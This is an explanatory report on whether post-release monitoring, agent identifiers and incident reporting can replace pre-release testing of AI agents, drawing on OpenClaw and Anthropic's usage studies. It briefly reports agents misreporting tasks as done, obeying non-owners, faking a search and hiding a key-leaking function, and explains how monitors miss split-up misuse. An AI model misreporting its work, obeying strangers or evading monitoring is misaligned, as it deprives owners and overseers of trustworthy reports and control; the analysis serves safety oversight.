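# Monitoring, agent identification and staged rollout after release as substitutes for testing before release

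## What tests before release leave uncovered

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps with limited human direction. Companies test agents before release for harmful behaviour, such as deleting a customer's files, leaking a password or helping someone commit fraud. These tests cover only a small part of the situations in which people will later use the agents. Researchers, companies and regulators have therefore proposed measures that take effect after release, such as monitoring use and reporting incidents. How far these measures can replace testing depends first on what the tests miss.

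### Agents, scaffolds and memory

The core of a present-day agent is a language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a mailbox by itself. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and a loop in which to act.

A personal assistant agent might read its owner's mail, run code and remember past sessions. When the owner asks it to deal with an invoice, the scaffold puts the request into the model's prompt with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox, and the scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the prompt. The model then outputs a short script to check the sums, which the scaffold also runs. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished. The scaffold then saves a note to persistent memory, perhaps that the owner likes this supplier paid at once,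 and loads it into the prompt of later sessions. Because of this memory, two copies of the assistant that were identical when installed will differ after a month of use, even though nobody has changed the model.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant first published in November 2025, runs on the user's machine. It takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram and calls an outside model, for instance Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. Users extend it with skills, which are folders of written instructions for a task or a tool.

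Such an agent involves several parties. The developer trained the model. The model provider, which is often but not always the developer, serves it to users or customers. The operator sets up and runs the particular agent; the assistant's operator is its owner. A service provider is the website, tool, bank or platform on which the agent acts.

The deployment arrangement is who runs the model, who runs the scaffold, and on whose hardware. A developer can run everything on its own servers. An operator can instead use a third-party framework, a scaffold that someone other than the developer wrote and runs, and call the developer's model over the internet. Or the operator can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer, and run the whole agent on a machine at home. The developer can observe less of the agent as more of its parts move off the developer's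 servers.

### Thirty thousand configurations

Pre-release coverage is the share of situations an agent will meet in use that its pre-release tests represent. Multiplication shows why it is small. Suppose people run the assistant's model in 20 scaffolds, with 50 sets of tools, three states of memory (empty, a few weeks old, or containing a false entry), and ten mixes of partner models that exchange messages with the agent. That makes 20 × 50 × 3 × 10 = 30,000 configurations for a single task. These numbers are invented, and on the low side. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) studied the 473 most downloaded skills in one public repository for OpenClaw, and a user who installs just two of them has 111,628 pairs to choose from.

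Testers usually try far fewer combinations of model and scaffold than people use after release. *DCAS* (2026) reports that scores for agents that operate a computer's command line mostly come from a single scaffold, typically the one on which the developer trained the model. It found that performance drops under other scaffolds, and it treats the drops as real failures rather than noise. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in one purpose-built scaffold because products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw differ in their tools and retry rules and change between releases, which would make scores impossible to reproduce after an update. This allows a fair ranking of models, but the scores describe a configuration built for testing. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that a bare model's answers predict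 how an agent built on it will behave. It calls the assumption unsubstantiated but concedes that the evidence against it is preliminary.

A large number of configurations matters only if they behave differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate model calls and merges the replies. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, but much of that drop may come from the test itself, because the splitting step removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and so changed what the models were asked. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared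 with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

Some scores changed much more than the averages, which on their own suggest that many of the 30,000 configurations could be near-duplicates. On identical questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A tester who knew only the average would have been wrong about both models, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The benchmarks also consisted of questions and answers, and none gave a model access to a mailbox.

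Memory and standing instructions seem to matter more once the agent can act. Nöther and colleagues started from a fresh OpenClaw-style installation, with no attacker involved, and let a search program rewrite the agent's files: its persona, notes about the user, long-term memory and list of periodic chores. The program was not allowed to ask for the harmful action or hide instructions. Each altered agent then ran in a simulation with imitation tools. For 75.1% of the skills, the search found at least one configuration in which the agent took a harmful action, after changing 2.5 files on average. A separate judge model rated only 8.2% of the successful configurations as malicious. The results show that bad configurations exist and are easy to find, but not how often ordinary users end up with one, because each search could try up to 125 variants and the main results come from a single model,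 Gemma4-31b.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers interacted with live agents that had persistent memory, email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. It documents eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people who were not their owners and agents that reported a task as done when the state of the system showed otherwise. A test of the model alone can miss both failures because it includes no strangers and no system state to check the agent's report against.

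The same agent can do well in one place and badly in another. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how Anthropic had an agent run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, but an improved version did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same version lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear bounds at deployment and a fairly stable level of risk, and that neither is true of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists open-ended operating environments, tool integration and interactions between agents among the reasons conventional evaluation does not suit agents.

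### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the developer nonetheless makes 30,000 runs and sees no failure. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of *n* clean runs solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, this *p* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is familiar from drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a trial in which no patient suffers a given side effect does not show that the drug never causes it, and that 3 divided by the number of patients gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk.

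If a system completes 30,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 5 million sessions would produce 500 failures. An operator might tolerate 500 clumsy emails, but probably not 500 wiped disks.

The bound is also an average over whatever the tester sampled. If the tester ran each of 30,000 configurations once, a single clean run is compatible, at the same 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 95% for that configuration. Establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 for every configuration separately would take 30,000 clean runs each, or 900 million in all.

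Users also don't spread themselves evenly over the grid. A configuration that fails in half its runs has an even chance of passing its one test. If it then accounts for 5% of 5 million sessions, it alone produces 125,000 failures. The original bound is still correct, but it describes a mixture in which that configuration had a weight of 1 in 30,000.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why tests before release miss failures. Test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so tests miss rare failures because of scale alone. The queries in use may also differ in kind from those in the tests. The paper offers a partial remedy for the problem of scale. Its method estimates the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous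 queries in a small sample to the still more dangerous ones that a larger sample would contain. Using 900 queries, it predicted the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse forecasts. The method assumes that test queries and queries in use come from the same distribution, so it does not address differences in kind.

A developer can often fix a failure that appears in testing, but not a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on *R*ₜ, the probability that after *t* sessions of testing, the next session shows a failure unlike any so far. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. The procedure updates the bound after every session and stops testing when it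 falls below a chosen tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − α, *R* is then below ε, where α is the risk of error the developer accepts. Unlike an ordinary confidence bound, this one stays valid even if the developer keeps checking it and uses the results to decide when to stop. But the guarantee applies to a fixed target distribution of inputs, with an extension for shifts that the developer knows, so it doesn't cover unknown shifts such as those caused by a scaffold that someone else publishes later.

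The most direct answer to the problem of distribution is to sample from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut past conversations off at a user's message, had a candidate model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between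 the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

The gap is wider for agents. The forecasts left out traffic from business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which outside software, including third-party frameworks, calls the model. A separate experiment simulated tool use on roughly 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees, and a judge model could barely tell the simulated continuations from real ones. For this, the simulator needed the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls, which a developer has for its own staff but seldom for anyone else. Williams and colleagues add that new third-party tools can shift the distribution, and that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million (the chance of seeing it at least once is about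 one in ten).

### Changes after release

Tests before release do not account for what users and deployers do to a system afterwards. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives this as its reason for looking at deployed agents. In the paper, a deployer is whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users. People fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. They connect it to outside tools and write scaffolds, which structure the calls to it so that it pursues goals more effectively. If an owner adds a banking tool to the personal assistant, the developer may never have tested the resulting agent. Some scaffolds written after release also make the model more capable.

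### What a substitute would have to do

A test before release, when it works, stops a bad configuration before any user meets it. To do the same job, a measure after release requires four things. Someone must observe the harmful action or its traces. Someone must attribute the action to the agent, the operator and the model responsible, because otherwise nobody knows which of the 30,000 configurations to repair. Someone must respond before the damage is complete or other copies of the agent repeat it. And someone must use the lesson to improve the model, the scaffold or the next round of tests.

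Any of the four can fail while the others succeed. If the assistant forwards a folder of tax records to a stranger, the mail company may notice an unusual attachment, but the message came from the owner's ordinary account and carries no sign that software sent it. The owner may find out that evening, too late to recall the records. The people who maintain the scaffold may never hear of it. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's summary of the 2024 paper for general readers, makes the related point that information does not reduce risk unless the people who hold it have effective processes for acting on it, and that delay could be harmful.

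A substitute for testing must meet a higher standard than a complement. A complement adds protection to tests that stay as they are, whereas a substitute lets a developer test less, or release despite known gaps, with no more expected harm than fuller testing would have left. Chan writes that tests before release "cannot completely substitute for post-deployment visibility measures", but this does not imply that measures after release can replace the tests, and people dispute whether anyone should accept that exchange at all. A monitor that prevents a third of the harm is a useful complement, but it fails as a substitute if the developer relied on it to skip tests that would have prevented half.

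Proposed measures after release fall into five categories. In usage monitoring, software or human reviewers analyse a deployed model's inputs, outputs and actions, usually for the model provider. Agent identifiers are labels or credentials that show that an agent is acting, and possibly which agent it is and whom it acts for. Third-party checks are controls applied by the websites, tool providers and cloud companies whose services an agent needs. Under staged access, a developer releases a system to successively larger or less vetted groups and decides before each expansion whether to continue. Incident reporting collects accounts of harm and near misses, with activity logs (stored records of what an agent received and did) as evidence, so that investigators can find the cause and others can correct it.

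## What the developer can see when others run the agent

Each of these measures depends on someone observing the agent. The developer is the obvious candidate because it trained the model and can change it, but how much of the agent's work the developer can see depends on how the agent is deployed.

Suppose a thief posing as a supplier emails the personal assistant's owner an invoice, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The owner tells the assistant to deal with it. The assistant finds the email, checks the sums with a script and, relying on its saved note about the supplier, immediately orders a payment.

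A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold normally resends the whole prompt with each request, including the loaded memory and the output of every tool so far. Whoever serves the model therefore receives a lot of text, but only what the scaffold includes in the prompt.

### One invoice in five arrangements

The developer sees most when the owner uses the developer's own product. Anthropic, for example, wrote the scaffold for its coding agent, Claude Code, and also serves the model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company can link Claude Code requests across sessions and follow a piece of work from start to finish. If the invoice assistant were such a product, the email, the script, the memory and the payment order would all reach the developer in sequence, under one customer account. Even then, a person might not read them.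 For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying records and had Claude classify them instead.

An owner can also install a third-party framework and give it an API key, a secret string that identifies the account the model provider should bill. The developer then receives much the same text, but as separate requests from the framework. It also knows who owns the key, so it can trace the payment order to the assistant's owner if that person bought the key. But if a start-up sells the assistant to 2,000 customers and uses a single key for all of them, the developer can trace the order only to the start-up. Blocking that key would stop all 2,000 assistants, including the one that paid the thief.

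Many businesses buy a developer's model through a cloud company, which is then the model provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude this way. Under Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, people who run Claude Code through one of these clouds contract with the cloud company, which also bills them. The cloud company therefore knows the customer, and its contract with the developer determines what the developer learns. A router is a business that accepts requests under one account and forwards each to one of many models. If the assistant uses one model to read the email and another to order the payment, the router handles both requests, but each developer receives only one and may know only the router's name.

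Anthropic does not let a company that hosts Claude Code inside its own product pay for or resell Claude usage on behalf of its users. Each user must sign in with their own key, subscription or cloud credential. This licensing condition also ties each user to a separate account. Companies that build other products on Claude use their own API keys, so their customers' traffic can still reach Anthropic under one company's name.

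Under a zero data retention contract, the model provider does not keep prompts and replies once it has answered. Anthropic offers this for Claude Code, though not to all organisations. An automatic check can still run while the invoice email passes through the provider's servers. But if the bank reports the fraud a week later, the provider has no stored text to search, so it cannot compare Thursday's payment with Monday's email.

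When someone runs an open-weight model on rented computers, the developer receives no prompts, tool calls or names. The hosting company has the customer's account and payment details and can measure how heavily the machines are used. To learn that an agent had paid a false invoice, it would have to inspect the customer's machine or traffic, which is not part of ordinary hosting. The developer loses sight of the agent because the model was downloaded, not because of its licence. An owner who calls an open-weight model on its developer's own servers is as visible to the developer as any other API customer.

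If the model runs on the owner's own hardware, there is no hosting company to observe the assistant either. The bank still receives the payment order and the email provider still receives the search, but they may not be able to tell the assistant's activity from the owner's.

The table shows who receives each kind of information. Resale and zero retention have separate rows because they hide different things.

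| Deployment arrangement | Prompt, including loaded memory | Memory left on disk | Tool calls | Results | Operator's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | Developer | Whoever hosts the scaffold | Developer, linked into sessions | Developer, as the tools report them | Developer, from the customer account |
| Developer's API and a third-party framework | Developer | Operator or framework's host | Developer, request by request | Developer, if the scaffold returns them | Developer knows the key's owner, who may serve many operators |
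| Resale through a cloud or router | Reseller; developer if the contracts allow | Operator or framework's host | Reseller; developer if the contracts allow | Reseller, if the scaffold returns them | Reseller; often not the developer |
| Zero data retention | Model provider, until it has replied | Operator or framework's host | Model provider, until it has replied | Model provider, until it has replied | Model provider knows the account |
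| Open-weight model on rented computers | Operator | Operator | Operator; service providers see the actions that reach them | Operator | Hosting company knows the account |
| Open-weight model on the operator's hardware | Operator | Operator | Operator; service providers see the actions that reach them | Operator | Service providers know the accounts that the agent uses |

### What OpenClaw sends and what it keeps

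OpenClaw is a practical example of the division between sent and unsent text. Its central component, the gateway, is a program that runs continuously on the operator's machine. According to Gruber and Hilgert (2026) in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, the gateway opens and closes sessions, passes messages from Telegram, WhatsApp or Slack to the right agent, and runs the agent's tools, which range from shell commands to a web browser.

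For each request, OpenClaw builds a system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation, from a set of plain files. One describes the agent's personality and limits, and another lists details of its surroundings, such as the names of other computers it can log in to. A third, MEMORY.md, holds long-term memories. The agent also has a log for each day, and its standing instructions tell it to read the two most recent logs when a session starts. If the assistant saved the thief's account number to memory on Monday, the number reaches the model provider whenever OpenClaw loads that entry, though the entry might not include where the number came from.

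The provider can learn more about an agent's skills than about its tools. It receives a skill's written instructions when the agent uses them, but a tool is code that runs on the operator's machine, and the provider receives only its name and description. If someone altered a payment tool so that it also sent a copy of every invoice to a stranger, the model's requests to use the tool would look the same as before.

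OpenClaw can also act without being messaged. A file called HEARTBEAT.md lists chores for the agent to do periodically in its main session, such as checking for urgent mail. Operators and agents can also set up scheduled jobs, which run in the main session or a separate one. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder could lead the agent to create a scheduled job or edit the heartbeat file, depending on what else was in the prompt. The provider receives the resulting requests but not the schedule. It can sometimes infer a schedule from the text, and heartbeat checks appeared as a distinct kind of use in Anthropic's study.

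The provider also has to rely on what the scaffold reports about the agent's actions. Anthropic writes that it cannot determine whether the financial trades Claude orders are executed, and it believes many apparent data thefts in its records were tests. Human supervision is just as hard to confirm. OpenClaw can hold a risky tool call until the owner approves it, but the approval happens on the owner's machine, so an agent that waits for permission before every payment may look the same to the provider as one that never asks.

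OpenClaw's design does not determine what the developer can see, because a developer can host the software on its own servers. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes KimiClaw, a service in which Moonshot AI runs OpenClaw in the cloud with its own Kimi model. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, offers a similar service called MaxClaw. These hosted agents belong in the table's first row, since their memory files and schedules are on machines that the developer controls. KimiClaw's website also blocks messages that contain certain terms, such as the path of a sensitive system file, before they reach the agent. Users can instead connect the website to a copy of OpenClaw on their own machine, in which case the files stay on that machine but the messages pass through Moonshot's servers.

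### Evidence on the operator's disk

To find out what an investigator could recover, Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine and performed one action at a time. They saved an image of the disk after each action and compared successive images to see which files had changed. They also read the source code to learn what the files were for.

Nearly all the evidence lay in one hidden folder. The most useful files were the session transcripts, which record each tool call with its arguments, result, time and any error. For the false invoice, they would show the mailbox search, the script, the payment order and the bank's response. Messages sent through Telegram included the sender's name and user number.

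A model provider that keeps its records would also have much of this text, scattered over many requests. Other evidence exists only on the disk, including the list of scheduled jobs and a history of each run. An investigator can use these to identify actions that no message from the owner prompted. Copies of old configuration files show which model and permissions the agent had around the time of the fraud. An index links the sessions to one another and to any subagents, the temporary helpers that handle part of a task for an agent. When an operator deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index and renames the transcript but leaves the file on the disk.

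Even so, the disk does not hold the exact text that OpenClaw sent to the model, so an investigator has to estimate it from memory files that may have changed since. The transcripts help because they record what the agent read from those files and wrote to them, but they miss any edits the owner made by hand. The provider's copy of the request may be the best evidence of whether the prompt included the thief's email when the model ordered the payment. Under zero retention, the provider keeps no copy, and the exact prompt may no longer exist anywhere.

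The model's reasoning can also be missing. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model provider returns, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries or encrypted text. Some models return their full reasoning in plain text, so if the operator runs an open-weight model at home, there could be a fuller record of why the agent paid the invoice, but on a disk that only the operator can access.

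Operators can alter these files, and the check against that is weak. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcripts with OpenClaw's separate event logs, because a tool call that appears only in the logs may mean someone has edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours when it starts up, so the comparison will often be impossible by the time a bank asks about a payment from the previous week.

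Gruber and Hilgert tested one version of fast-changing software on one operating system and did not examine working memory or network traffic, so other investigators may recover more or less evidence. The developer's larger obstacle is getting access to the disk, which belongs to the operator. The operator may never notice the fraud, may not want to report it, or may have committed it. Without the operator's help or a legal order, the developer has only the requests.

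### Separate requests from one agent

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into sessions of agent activity. It therefore studied API traffic one tool call at a time and could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code. Examining calls separately can miss harm that an agent does through a series of steps that each look ordinary.

Each request does include some history. Anthropic analysed every tool call together with the system prompt and the conversation up to that point. If the assistant reads the false email and pays the invoice in one unbroken session, the request that leads to the payment will usually contain the email, so a reviewer who saw only that request could still spot the fraud. This becomes harder when the request doesn't include the earlier history.

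OpenClaw has several such breaks. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the scaffold replaces earlier parts with a summary, which may leave out the sender's address. A subagent starts with a task description written by the main agent, which appears in the subagent's transcript as though a user had sent it. A scheduled job may run in its own session. An operator can also switch to another company's model mid-session, so the requests before and after the switch go to different providers.

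Suppose that on Monday the assistant reads the thief's email and saves the new account number to memory, and on Thursday a scheduled job pays all invoices that are due. To someone reviewing the requests, the assistant appears to be updating a supplier's details on Monday and paying a known supplier on Thursday, using the account number in its memory. To recognise the fraud, the reviewer would need to connect Thursday's account number with Monday's email, but nothing in Thursday's requests refers to Monday's.

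The API key helps show which requests came from the same agent, but one key can cover thousands of agents running at once. The provider could also look for requests that repeat the text of earlier ones, which should work well within a session but fail between sessions. A scaffold could label each request with a session number, but the people who write and run the scaffold would have to cooperate, and anyone who wanted to hide a connection could remove the label or use a second key. Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on ways to link requests while protecting privacy. Even a perfect method at one provider would miss steps that an agent took with another company's model.

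In an accident, a session label would probably survive, because the owner of the invoice assistant has no reason to hide anything. Deliberate misuse is harder to trace. A criminal who wants help breaking into a company can have one agent list the company's computers, another write a program that tries passwords, and a third sort the stolen files, each under a different account. Anthropic can connect these steps if the criminal uses Claude Code under a single account, but if the criminal uses three API keys, it may see three customers with unremarkable jobs.

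### Anthropic's limits on third-party frameworks

A model provider can influence which arrangement people use through its prices, as Anthropic did in 2026. On 3 April, Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code, announced that from the next day Claude subscriptions would no longer cover use through OpenClaw and similar tools. According to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026), customers could still connect these tools to Claude if they paid for extra usage or used an API key.

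Cherny said the reason was capacity, because Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the way such tools use the model. This is plausible because OpenClaw agents can run all day, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* reports that a $20 subscription could power agents that would have cost hundreds of dollars through the API. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then shutting out open-source software, an explanation that, like Cherny's, does not involve monitoring.

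Anthropic then changed its policy more than once. In May it announced a monthly credit that subscribers could spend in third-party apps built on its Agent SDK, a toolkit for writing agents. It paused that plan on 15 June, and according to a notice in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, third-party apps still draw on subscription limits. In practice, how such use was billed seems to have been less clear. In July, Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, quoted a warning in another third-party coding agent that Anthropic would bill it separately, by the amount of text processed. On 7 October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some of its subscriptions. Its legal rules meanwhile forbid outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending users' requests through subscription accounts.

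The effect on what Anthropic can see depends on where OpenClaw's users went. Those who replaced a subscription login with an API key send Anthropic much the same text as before, under a different kind of account. If users moved to Claude Code, Anthropic can follow their sessions from start to finish. OpenClaw's documentation from June describes an option between these two, which is to run OpenClaw through the command-line version of Claude Code. Anthropic's software then handles the requests, which may make them easier to link, but OpenClaw's memory and schedule stay on the operator's machine.

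Other users had reason to leave Anthropic altogether. OpenClaw also accepts subscriptions from OpenAI and from the Chinese providers Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Steinberger pointed to this continued support when Anthropic announced its restriction. If an owner switches to one of these providers, the new provider sees the assistant's later requests, and Anthropic keeps at most a record of the earlier ones. If the owner runs an open-weight model at home instead, no provider receives the later requests.

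## Monitoring of use by the model provider

A model provider that receives an agent's prompts and tool calls still has to find the few harmful ones among millions. Large providers first scan every request with software, then have investigators read a tiny fraction.

### From a suspicious request to a banned account

The first stage is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, for example by separating requests for help breaking into a computer from all other text. It scores the prompt before the main model replies, or the reply as it appears. If the score passes a threshold, the provider can refuse the request, or answer it and record a flag. Some classifiers, called probes, read the main model's internal calculations instead of its text. Probes need little extra computation because the main model has to do those calculations anyway.

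With agents, the provider may also be able to intervene after the model issues a tool call and before the call runs. Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which, according to OpenAI, a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI can do this because it also wrote the scaffold. If the invoice assistant runs in a third-party framework, the provider can withhold a reply that contains a payment order, but it cannot recall the reply after sending it.

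One flag is weak evidence about a customer, so the provider can add up flags by account. A student may ask once how password cracking works, but a customer who asks about it every night and also requests maps of company networks deserves a closer look. Keeping the count by account is also practical because the provider can suspend accounts. The count means less when many customers share one API key, because one criminal's flags are then mixed with everyone else's requests.

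In the next stage, the provider analyses stored traffic. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers. A model writes a title and description for each group, and Clio drops groups that are too small. Analysts might see a group titled "help with tax forms" and its share of traffic, but not the conversations. Under zero data retention, there is no past traffic to group.

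Investigators examine what these stages detect. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Its automated safeguards and its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse, had found the accounts. The number doesn't measure how well the monitoring works, because nobody knows how many such accounts it missed.

The provider can respond by blocking a request, suspending an account or warning the victims. It can also change the classifiers or the model. After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its probes to warning signs found in the analysis. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar use of lessons from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud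 and biological misuse. Banning an account is faster than retraining the model but affects only one customer. Retraining also changes the behaviour of agents in third-party frameworks once they switch to the retrained model.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Harmful sessions are so rare that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The monitor finds 90 harmful sessions, misses 10, and flags about 10,000 harmless ones.

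In general, let *b* be the share of sessions that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The probability that a flagged session is harmful is then

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *b* at 1 in 100,000, only 0.9% of flags are right. Catching every harmful session would raise that share only to 1.0%. For half the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall to about nine wrong flags per million harmless sessions. If an investigator needs ten minutes per session, reviewing the 10,090 flagged sessions would take nearly 1,700 hours.

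A second stage can remove most of this work, because it reads only what the first has flagged and can use a slower, more capable model. Suppose this model also catches 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It passes on 81 harmful sessions and about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half the remaining flags are correct, and reading them takes about 30 hours. But the two stages together miss 19 harmful sessions, compared with 10 for the first stage alone.

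The provider can catch some of the missed sessions by setting the first stage to flag more sessions. If that stage flagged 99 of the 100 harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, the second stage would send investigators 89 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, which would take about 180 hours to read.

These figures assume that the two models' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic. For example, both models may flag requests from a security consultant who has permission to test a client's network. If the second model cleared only half of the 10,000 false alarms, 5,000 would still reach the investigators.

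Counting flags per account helps when a few customers do most of the harm. Suppose 100,000 customers have 100 sessions each, and investigators open only accounts with at least three flags. If false flags fall at random, about 15 innocent accounts will reach three. Ten criminals with ten harmful sessions each will almost certainly reach three as well, so ten of the 25 accounts the investigators open will belong to criminals. If the 100 harmful sessions belong to 100 different customers, the same rule finds hardly any of them. Accidents tend to follow this second pattern, because an agent that wipes its owner's disk may do it only once.

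Anthropic has measured how much computation classifiers add and how often they refuse ordinary requests, though these classifiers targeted a narrow category of requests, mainly for help with chemical and similar weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that screening prompts and replies added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version, in which classifiers that need little computation read everything and pass suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. It used a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read whole exchanges, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. Per 10 million requests, that would be 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 extra refusals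 under the earlier system. Monitoring agents is harder, because deleting files and sending mail are dangerous in some sessions and routine in most.

### A million tool calls

A classifier can find only the kinds of harm that someone has defined for it. A provider can train one on past examples of fraud, but it has no examples of a failure that nobody has thought of. The provider can also group past traffic without defining the harm in advance. If the thief sent the false invoice to 3,000 assistants, the cases in which agents changed a supplier's bank details and paid the same day might form a group, and an analyst might ask why. A single false invoice would go unnoticed in a large group about bookkeeping.

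Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy applied this approach to a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. The researchers used Claude to score each call, in context, from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be working. They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in this sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all calls concerned software engineering.

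A tester might not have thought to include some of the riskier groups, such as one in which agents moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories. In the riskiest example that Anthropic lists, which averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, agents hid an API-key-leaking function inside apparently ordinary software. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests, but it could not tell tests from real use.

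For Claude Code, the researchers could also measure how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came from users handing over longer tasks as well as from better models.

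People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. On the API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Testing before release could not have produced these figures, because they depend on what users do after months with the product.

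The 80% and 73% figures are still a model's estimates about itself. The researchers compared Claude's classifications with internal data where they could, and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so both figures are probably too high. Approval steps outside the prompt would have the opposite effect, making the estimates too low. The sample also gives extra weight to long jobs with many tool calls, and it covers a single provider, whose customers may differ from those of others.

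Anthropic's system excludes groups with too few calls or customers, which is a more serious limit for finding rare failures. The exclusion protects privacy, but a dangerous behaviour that affects only one customer will not appear in the results. A later analysis by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A bigger sample helps detect uncommon behaviour shared by many customers, but does little to detect behaviour that occurs once.

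### An espionage campaign in Claude Code

Two incidents show how monitoring performed when the provider could see almost everything. The first took place in Claude Code.

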